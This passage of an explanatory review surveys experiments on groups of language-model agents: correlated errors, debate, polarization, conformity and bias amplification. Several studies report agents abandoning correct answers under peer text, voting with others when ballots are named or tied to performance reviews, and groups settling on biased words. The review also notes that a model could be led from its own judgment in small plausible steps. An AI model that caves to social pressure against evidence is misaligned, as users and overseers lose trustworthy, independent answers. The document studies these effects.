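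Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged how sentences relate to each other were worth about 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not correct the models that were wrong because they usually chose the same wrong answer.

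*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Differences in the questions could explain part of the gap, because the human figure comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

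Overlapping errors limit what agents can gain from talking to each other, but they don't show how agents respond to one another. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied those responses in five copies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The copies first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

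Copies that reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers. Without this condition, researchers could have mistaken many of those changes for peer influence. Of the answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the copies saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

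Hao and colleagues found that when at least one peer had the right answer, 33% of wrong answers became right and 24% of right answers became wrong, after adjusting for how many peers supported a copy's first answer. But about half of the copies that were wrong, and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, had no peer with the right answer.

The exchange did not improve the group's decisions. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies shared their full reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, sharing reasoning corrected the majority answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more text. These results cover a single round among copies of an older model, and the rates varied widely between models. Reconsidering alone changed 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% from Qwen3-Plus. Multiple-choice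 answers have no scale on which a group could become more extreme, so the experiment measured how well agents used each other's information, not whether they polarized.

Longer debates can remove the independence that agents start with. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered separately. Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. Treating the final agreement as three separate confirmations would be the credulous Bayesian's mistake.

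### Telling sound updating from overcounting

One sign of sound updating is that members shared information that some of them lacked. A company could ask its reviewers to list the evidence they know before a meeting, then compare the lists with what they said in it. If reviewers shifted without hearing anything new, overcounting is a likely explanation, but they may also have learned from a colleague's opinion, which is evidence if the colleague reached it independently. With AI agents, researchers can read every message. They can also check which answers change without any discussion, as Hao and colleagues did.

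Whether a shift toward an extreme is sound also depends on whether the sources are independent and whether the group takes that into account. Researchers could tell some groups that three reports describe separate tests and tell others that they describe the same test. With the numbers in Glaeser and Sunstein's example and a signal of 1 in each report, careful groups would reach 0.43 if told the tests were separate and 0.2 if told they were the same, while credulous groups would reach 0.43 either way.

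Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also help distinguish sound updating from overcounting, since both make a group more confident but only sound updating justifies the confidence. Suppose a safety team's forecasts that models will fail particular tests typically rise from 60% to 88% after discussion. If about 88% of those models fail, the discussions helped. If only 60% do, the team was better calibrated before it met. This check requires many forecasts that resolve soon, so it can't be applied directly to a question like whether AI will cause human extinction.

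## Whether AI agents polarize, and whether social motives move them

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's 1969 experiment to test whether groups of four AI agents polarize. They assigned the agents ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so each group started with an average of +1.5. The agents discussed one question until they agreed, then each gave a final rating. Polarization would have moved the average closer to +3.

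### Four agents and a rating scale

Liu and colleagues ran the discussion in 24 configurations, each combining a model (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash or Gemma 4 26B) with particular prompt wordings. The average barely moved, with a mean shift of −0.09 points and a standard deviation of 0.56. Given that much variation, the true mean shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.1, so any overall polarization was probably slight. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents compromised.

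The researchers then repeated the runs with one of several sentences added to every agent's instructions. Research on people suggested that four of these sentences would increase polarization and one would reduce it.

| Instruction to every agent | Expected effect on the shift | Measured effect | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
| Say what you think instead of settling in the middle | Increase | +0.09 | 6.2 |
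| Agree more easily with arguments you haven't heard | Increase | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Care about the question | Increase | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Treat the question as one of fact | Increase | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Avoid holding the group up | Decrease | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last effect was consistent enough to distinguish from zero. When agents were told to say what they thought, the amount of discussion more than doubled, but their ratings did not become reliably more extreme.

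This result is weaker evidence against the argument-pool explanation than it seems. Liu and colleagues describe giving the agents ratings, but not arguments to support them. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, so they probably knew much the same arguments, and they had only two or three speaking turns in which to share them. An instruction to favor unfamiliar arguments can have little effect if no agent has any to offer. A better test would give agents in some groups different arguments for the same side, and agents in other groups identical arguments. If argument pools matter, the groups with different arguments should polarize more.

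The experiment also left out social comparison as Roger Brown described it. None of the five instructions told agents to stay slightly ahead of the others.

### Pairs of risk-seeking agents

Okada, Garg and colleagues came closer to testing for a risky shift in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026). They had 400 pairs of agents play a foraging game that earlier researchers had tested on 764 people. Players choose among nine locations, and those with higher rewards carry a higher risk of capture by a predator. The agents first played alone. In the paired rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own, and the pair foraged at the midpoint. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with personas that made them risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking.

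Bolder and more cautious AI partners converged, as human partners do. People also adjusted their choices when a partner had just moved toward them, but the agents showed no detectable reciprocity of this kind.

Polarization concerns pairs whose members started on the same side. Risk-seeking agents chose an average location of about 7.2 alone and about 6.9 when paired with another risk-seeking agent. The comparison is approximate because the solo figure includes risk-seeking agents who later had more cautious partners, but it gives no sign of a risky shift. There was no cautious shift either. Risk-averse and neutral agents had a combined average of about 3.8 when alone, which is in the cautious half of the range, and about 4.1 when paired with each other.

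The agents did not talk to each other, so the game tested whether learning a partner's choices, without hearing any arguments, is enough to produce a shift. Teger and Pruitt's subjects shifted after learning only other people's positions. This model did not shift after learning a partner's choices, though the penalty for being captured also gave the agents a reason not to go further.

### When the model's bias sets the direction

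Groups of agents do shift in other experiments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models on moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Agents rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of the same model. All six models became more accepting of directly harming someone for the greater good, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The models did not become more accepting of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many.

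Human groups shift in the same direction, and a recent study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. On average, the six models showed a similar pattern, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so brought the most benefit, whereas Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some acts with worse overall consequences.

Whether this was polarization depends on where the agents started. When each model rated the direct-harm dilemmas on its own, the averages ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. These are below the neutral rating of 4, so on average the models leaned toward calling the acts unacceptable. Polarization would have made them stricter, but they became more lenient. Some individual dilemmas may have started above 4, and the averages don't show what happened to those.

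In a sample discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues published, two agents moved from one side of neutral to the other, mostly by repeating the same few points about coercion and empathy. They considered a parent who must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will kill, or lose both. The first four ratings were 2, 3, 4 and 5, and both agents ended the discussion at 6. One agent then went up to 7 in private.

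Part of the shift may have come from the chance to reconsider, rather than from other agents. Agents in the solo condition answered once, while those in groups went through six rounds and a private reflection. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o changed many answers when they reconsidered alone. Giving solo agents as many rounds as the groups had would show how much the discussion contributed.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a model's own tendencies can determine which way a group moves. In the study's game, two agents from a larger group meet at random, each picks one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent's prompt includes its last five meetings. For large groups, the researchers simulated agents using the model's measured probability of choosing each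 word.

GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents tended to settle on "African". They did so 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost always with 1,000. A test of a few agents could therefore miss a bias that appears in a larger group.

Some groups amplified a preference that individual agents already had, which resembles polarization, while others reversed it. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his" while Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her". An observer could not have predicted these outcomes from the agents' initial preferences alone.

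The game rewards agreement, and a choice between two words can't be more or less extreme, so the game shows how a group reaches consensus rather than how its views become more extreme. The main version also involved no discussion. When Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices, bias still grew with group size, but they have not yet fully tested whether reversals also occur.

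*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) found that different models changed their opinions differently in similar networks, although under its rules, two agents with identical opinions could not change each other's views. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), an early experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that agents could split into two extreme camps. But the agents started evenly spread across the scale, so the group had no initial lean to strengthen.

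Researchers could separate the effect of a group's initial lean from the model's bias by starting groups on both sides of neutral. Suppose a group that starts at +1.5 shifts by +0.1, and a group that starts at −1.5 shifts by −0.5. If the two influences simply add up, polarization moves each group 0.3 points further in the direction it already leaned, and the model's bias moves both groups 0.2 points in the negative direction. A researcher who ran only the positive group would miss most of the polarization because the bias would offset it. Liu and colleagues gave their agents ratings only on the positive side, so the small average shift they found could reflect two influences that nearly cancel out.

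### Conformity without a speaker

One objection to applying social psychology to AI agents is that they have no reputation to protect and no wish to be liked. If so, arguments might still change their positions, but social comparison could not.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) offers some support for this objection. Hu and Qu tested six small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on questions with known answers. After a model answered, it received additional text and answered again. In the main conditions, that text was six lines all giving the same wrong answer, and only the supposed source varied.

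| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer given | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from named people in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

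Most of the apparent conformity occurred even when the answer had no stated source. Without that condition, a researcher might have explained the whole 57.4% as peer pressure. Attributing the answer to unknown persons made it less persuasive than giving no source, and attributing it to experts made it more persuasive. Both results make sense if the models treated the text as evidence.

When Hu and Qu put the wrong answer in what looked like a corrupted log, the models abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers. This suggests that models do not defer to a statement with no speaker only because it seems to come from the user. Repetition does not clearly explain the effect either. In a separate test on two of the models, a single line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 74.7%.

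Hu and Qu interpret most of the effect as informational rather than normative influence. However, their experiment gave normative influence little chance to appear, because the questions had correct answers and the prompts mentioned no consequences for disagreeing. Informational influence also dominates among people in such conditions.

### Votes with social consequences

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. In the prompt, they gave the model a private preference and told it that several other participants preferred the other fruit. They then varied the social consequences of the vote while keeping everyone's opinions the same.

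Four of the six models voted with the others more often on a named ballot than on a secret one. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review, and four did so more often when they would keep working with the same people. One of the remaining two already voted with the others every time on a named ballot, so its rate could not rise.

A named ballot gives no information about which fruit would look better, so informational influence can't easily explain why it changed the votes. The result for continuing relationships is weaker evidence of normative influence, because that prompt contrasted regular teammates with strangers, and a model might treat a teammate's taste as more informative than a stranger's.

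These findings are compatible with Hu and Qu's. Text alone can overturn many factual answers, and social consequences can still affect choices based on taste. How much each matters will depend on what the agents are deciding and what information about the other agents is in their prompts.

Bito and colleagues also looked for two separate processes inside one Llama model. They compared the change in its internal activity when the ballot was switched to a named one with the change when the other participants had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. The model could be processing social pressure and information differently, or the result could reflect the different sentences in the prompts.

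An agent can also act as if it wants approval without wanting it. The text used to train language models describes many people who go along with colleagues when a boss is watching, and a model may continue a similar scenario in the same way. Knowing that agents conform on named ballots may be enough to predict how a group of them will vote, but the motive matters more for predicting what they will do in new situations. Someone who wants approval will look for it in many settings, while a learned response may depend on particular cues. GPT-5.1, for example, reacted strongly to a performance review but hardly at all to a named ballot.

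### Frontier models and plausible answers

Most of the models in these experiments are small or no longer current. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it tended to use. It was then given multiple-choice options, first without any other answers and then after being told that up to ten other participants had all chosen a word it picked less often.

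With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often on average when it was one they regularly used. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never produced but that was close in meaning to their usual choice, and zero for a word far from it. The models differed in how much they conformed, but none moved more than 2 points toward the distant words.

Asch's human subjects sometimes gave plainly wrong answers. If these models had mainly been trying to fit in, a distant word would have worked as well as a close one. The results look more like informational influence, in which the group helps a model choose among answers it already finds plausible. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test suggesting the same word without attributing it to anyone, so the experiment can't show how much of the 49-point increase depended on the other participants. Their prompts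 also attached no consequences to disagreeing.

These findings suggest that someone could lead a model away from its own judgment through a series of small, plausible steps. In Keshmirian and colleagues' sample discussion, the ratings rose by no more than one point at a time. It is an open question whether current frontier models would do the same in a group that starts with a shared lean.

### Conforming and outbidding

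Even agents that want approval won't necessarily polarize. As with people, an agent that only wants to fit in can match the others' position, and only one that wants to stand out has a reason to take a more extreme one.

Agents voting between two fruits or answering multiple-choice questions can't try to take a more extreme position than the group, because no option is more extreme than the group's choice. Bito and colleagues' evidence of normative influence is therefore evidence of conformity, which could even work against polarization. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, asking agents not to hold up the group lowered their final ratings. The risk-seeking pairs in Okada and colleagues' game could have tried to take bolder positions than each other and showed no sign of doing so, but the game gave them no credit for boldness in itself.

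Researchers could test for social comparison directly by showing agents the others' ratings, without any arguments, and asking for a new rating on the same scale. Some agents would expect the others to see and judge their answer, and some would answer in secret. If agents went beyond the group's average only when others could see their answers, that would match what social comparison predicts.

### Assigned opinions and prompt wording

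In several of these experiments, researchers assigned the agents' opinions. Liu and colleagues assigned ratings, Bito and colleagues a favorite fruit, and Okada and colleagues attitudes to risk. A model may give up an assigned opinion more easily than one it would express unprompted, or hold on to it more firmly as part of a role. Agents that do practical work often receive a task without an opinion about it, so their initial lean comes from the model and the material they read. Researchers can measure that lean by asking each agent for a private rating before the discussion.

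Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. Liu and colleagues found a shift of −0.44 with one version of the agents' background description, compared with −0.09 across all versions. In a separate experiment on contributions to a shared fund, they tested 26 wordings of a statement telling agents that they disliked ending up with less than others. They expected the statement to make agents contribute more often, but half of the wordings made agents contribute less often. Moving a different instruction from the end of the agents' profile to near the beginning removed about two-thirds of its effect. A group of agents that polarizes under one prompt may therefore not polarize under another that means the same thing.
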